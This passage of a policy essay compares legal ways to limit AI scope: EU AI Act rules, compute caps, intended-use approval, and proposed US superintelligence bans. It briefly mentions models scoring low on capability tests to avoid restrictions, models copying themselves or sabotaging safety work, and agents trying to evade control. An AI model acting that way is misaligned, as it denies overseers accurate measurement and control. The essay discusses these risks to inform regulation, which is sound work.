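| 10 | 1% | 37% |
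| 10 | 5% | 0.6% |

Real developers are not independent, since one company's violation would tempt the others and a strong inspector would deter them all. But the calculation shows why a permanent limit is much harder to keep than a temporary one. If three developers each have a 1% chance of breaking the limit each year, it has a 91% chance of lasting three years but only a 22% chance of lasting 50, even if costs never drop far enough for a fourth developer to join them.

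## How could a law limit scope?

A voluntary limit lasts only while every developer keeps to it, whereas a law can bind developers who would rather not comply. A regulator can also act within days, as California's did with Waymo's freeway permit. But legislators first have to decide which systems the law covers. They could base this on a system's intended use, the generality of the model inside it, the computing power used to train it, or particular abilities they consider dangerous.

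### Intended use

Medical regulators have limited products by intended use for decades. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives its result without a doctor interpreting the image. The authorisation covered one disease, one group of patients (adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease) and one model of camera. The maker had tested the program on 900 patients at ten clinics, and it was right in almost nine cases out of ten. This kind of rule can allow a program a good deal of autonomy because its task is so small.

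However, intended use depends largely on what the seller claims, so the rule restrains sellers much more than users. A company that offers a chatbot for general information usually isn't selling a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. American doctors can generally use an authorised device for other purposes, although its maker isn't allowed to promote it for them.

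The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies the same idea outside medicine. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of these duties until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

### Generality, and the case of ESM3

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The Act permits generality but requires the developer to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

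Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

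The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Training the largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model, took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times the threshold. But ESM3 produces proteins, and the guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, however much computing power their training took.

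The guidelines are only a rule of thumb, and the Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. There is a reasonable argument that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, since it can propose a protein's sequence, predict its shape and infer its function, and other researchers can adapt it to further jobs. The Act's annex on systemic risk also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Because it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the Commission would have to designate it individually. A developer might also rely on the Act's exemption for models that serve only scientific research.

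ESM3 is probably not general-purpose under the current guidelines. Under the Act's wording alone, the answer depends on whether designing a protein and predicting its shape are two tasks or two parts of one, the same difficulty that divides researchers over AlphaFold. This is an odd basis for a safety rule, because if ESM3 could help someone make a weapon, it would be equally dangerous however a court counted its tasks.

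### Computing power

Operations are easier to count than tasks. The table shows how long a training run on 10,000 chips would take to reach each of four thresholds, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Operations in training | What the threshold does | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Helps identify general-purpose models under the EU guidelines | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk | 29 days |
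| 10²⁶ | Triggers government testing under S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025 | About 9 months |
| 10²⁷ | Sets the upper limit in Aguirre's proposal | About 8 years |

A company could reach Aguirre's cap in under ten months with 100,000 chips, but it could hardly hide that many. Aguirre would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, about the speed of 250,000 of these chips working at once. Models above either limit would remain illegal until countries agreed to raise that limit.

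A fixed cap on training computation allows more capable systems as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would then start to cover ordinary products. Computing power is also a poor measure of breadth, since a weather model might use more of it than a chatbot.

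Developers could try to get around a cap by splitting the work. Suppose a developer trains one model with 9.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under Aguirre's limit, and then uses its answers to train a second model with another 2 × 10²⁵. Counted alone, the second run uses only a fiftieth of the permitted amount. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* proposes counting every computation that could have changed a model's output, unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. This would put the second model's total just over the cap. The method is sound, but it requires honest records of where all the training data came from.

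Aguirre combines the caps with stricter liability. Normally, someone harmed by such a product would have to show that the company was careless. For systems high in autonomy, generality and capability, Aguirre wants strict liability, which means the victim need only show that the system caused the harm. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives could be personally liable too. A developer could avoid these rules by leaving out one of the three properties, for example by making an agent ask before it acts.

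Liability deters poorly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected damage to society is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million. Insurance requirements could narrow that gap. They would not help after a disaster that left no functioning courts, which is presumably why Aguirre also wants the caps.

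### Dangerous abilities

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if people still outperformed it at most things.

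The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a broader description in their earlier summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that matched people would be AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, and "a broad range" is easier to satisfy than "most". Under either wording, someone has to decide which domains count.

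Neither description mentions autonomy as a separate condition, but the 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, does. To count as superintelligence, a system must also be able to operate alone for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives. The bill would not ban such systems outright. According to Congress Docket, it would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

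The Sanders and Casar bill goes further by also banning systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names the last three, and an article in Reason names the others. A narrow system could have one of these traits. ESM3 might fall outside the EU's rules because it isn't general enough, but this bill would still apply to it if it gave real help with designing a biological weapon. The ban would also cover possession, so a university with a copy on its server could be breaking the law.

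Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop immediately. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. Companies would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

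In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorse the bill, but says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Opponents of a pause also argue that China would continue developing AI. The sponsors respond in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that the United States should seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

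### Would the ban cover systems already in use?

In November 2026, Del Schlangen objected in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models. The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that today's models can get past restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, and a model with either one would be banned.

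Schlangen adds that the bill treats a trait as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, which punishes developers for what a system might become rather than for any harm it has done. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could face prison for building something forbidden without meaning to.

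The objection is strong as it applies to the wording of these traits. Almost any capable model can accelerate research to some degree, and the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but as Schlangen points out, the ban covers a system that automates research regardless of speed. Deception is even harder to define narrowly, since a literal reading would include a poker program that bluffs.

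The sponsors have replied only in part. Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and mentioned the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That reassures the maker of a small diagnostic program, but not a laboratory whose general model can write research code. The sponsors may well accept that the bill would affect such a laboratory, because they cited current models' abilities as a reason for the law.

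In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that in turn designs better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna had already proposed a temporary ban on such systems, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A ban on this one activity would not affect most existing products, but legislators would still have to define it. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A definition would have to specify how much of the work people must do, and there are many cases between a researcher who uses AI to find bugs and a laboratory where agents choose and run every experiment.

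### Rules for uses and impacts

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation, and that law should address the uses and impacts of AI instead. The same model might sort a hospital's letters, where a missed letter delays an appointment, and summarise evidence for a police force, where a misleading summary could leave a child in danger. Testing the model by itself can't show which task it will be used for, so a rule for the model would probably be too strict for the hospital or too lax for the police.

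Rules about impacts also cover harmful systems that no definition of advanced AI would include. Robodebt worked without machine learning, so a limit on generality, computing power or dangerous abilities would not have covered it. A rule that the government must prove each debt before collecting it would have stopped the scheme, whatever technology calculated the debts.

The approach is less convincing when many products share one fault. If a thousand companies build on the same model, each would have to find a hidden weakness that the developer could look for once and fix for everyone. The EU partly addresses this by requiring developers to give information to the companies that use their models, which a law can do while still putting its strictest rules on uses.

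In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against drastic limits. They argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email providers and banks are better placed to catch the fraud, because they see where the message goes and what happens to the money.

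They also think that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would make society more fragile. Enforcement would become harder as the cost of training fell, and if it failed, people who had relied on it would have few other defences. Everyone would also depend on a handful of models, so one flaw could do damage everywhere. They prefer resilience, which means preparing institutions to resist attacks, limit the damage and recover. Better computer security and stronger public-health systems would be useful even if forecasts about AI proved wrong, whereas a ban on advanced systems would achieve nothing if the danger did not exist.

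Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position to account for faster progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want existing institutions reformed and consider resilience the most neglected defence.

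The argument about speed is less persuasive for a laboratory that lets agents run its experiments than for a hospital or a court. A hospital or court must train staff and change its procedures, while few people outside the laboratory have to adopt anything.

### Do rules on use come too late?

People who fear loss of control reply that a dangerous system might never reach the stage at which rules on use apply. A laboratory could train a model and use it only for its own research. There would be no customers, no intended use to approve and no victims to bring a case, yet the model might copy itself or sabotage the laboratory's safety work. The Sanders and Casar bill tries to address this by covering development and internal deployment as well as public release.

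Resilience also depends on society surviving its first failures and learning from them. That has worked for driverless cars, since California could respond to Waymo's mistakes with a freeway ban. MIRI expects no second chance with a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours. If MIRI is right, a regulator who waits for evidence of harm will act too late to help.

Narayanan and Kapoor's side can answer that an AI system needs access to money, computers and people to do serious damage, and that each of these gives defenders a chance to stop it. Limiting this access also makes it harder for humans to grab power. The disagreement is largely about whether small failures will come before large ones. If agents get caught making clumsy attempts to evade control for years before one could succeed, lawmakers can adapt rules on use in time. If the first serious attempt comes from a system already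 more capable than its overseers, only a limit on building it would have helped.

A country could have both kinds of law, regulating hiring software by its effects on applicants while requiring permission to train the largest models. The two compete mainly for political attention and over how to treat today's leading models, which are ordinary products but also, according to the sponsors, precursors of superintelligence.

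### What an inspector could measure

A legal line is only as good as an inspector's ability to tell when someone has crossed it.

| Where the law draws the line | What an inspector can check | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Labels, advertising, contracts and records of use | Sell a general product and make no claims about the use |
| Generality | Scores on a broad set of tasks | Dispute which tasks count as distinct |
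| Computing power | Chips, electricity use and training records | Split the training or conceal where data came from |
| Dangerous ability | Results of tests designed to bring out the ability | Hide the ability instead of removing it |

Computing power is the easiest of these to verify but the least directly connected to harm. Dangerous ability is the most closely connected to harm but the hardest to verify. A model that helps an inspector plan a cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability. The inspector may have asked in the wrong way, the model may have scored low because high scores would bring restrictions, or unlearning may have hidden the knowledge without removing it. A law that relied on such tests would need inspectors with access to the model's internal workings and the right to fine-tune it, as an attacker would.

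Records of use are a useful supplement. If an inspector picks 3,000 logged sessions at random and all of them fall within the permitted scope, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 logged sessions fall outside it. In a service with a million sessions a day, there could still be about 1,000 violations daily. Inspectors also can't use these records to check a copy that the company runs without logging.

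### Extending a system after approval

A system may change after it is approved. Its maker can update it, a customer can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools, and an employer can stop requiring human approval for the system's actions. Each change could widen its scope while its certificate still lists the same name.

The FDA lets a maker of medical AI make some updates without a new application if it has submitted a plan describing which updates it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. This suits a cancer detector that learns from more scans. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general assistant, because its maker doesn't know what customers will ask it to do next year.

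Under European law, a company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of the system's provider, even if somebody else built it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

A threshold of one third of the original computing power is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words and word pieces, and a customer fine-tunes it on 10 million. The customer uses only about one millionth of the original computing power, but even brief fine-tuning can defeat safeguards or change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. A customer can also give a model a web browser or a bank password without any training.

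American legislators have begun to consider the same problem. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists independent verification organisations among the terms defined in a June 2026 House discussion draft, and apparently "material modification" too. To help limit scope, a definition of material modification would have to cover new tools, new permissions and the removal of human approval, as well as changes to the model.

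An approval could list exactly which tools and accounts a system may use, and lapse when any of them changes. Other organisations could then help enforce it. If a company had approval for an agent that only reads invoices, its bank could reject any payment the agent tried to make, without judging whether the payment was harmful. The bank could do this only if it knew the request came from an agent, and an agent that logs in with an employee's password looks like the employee to the bank.
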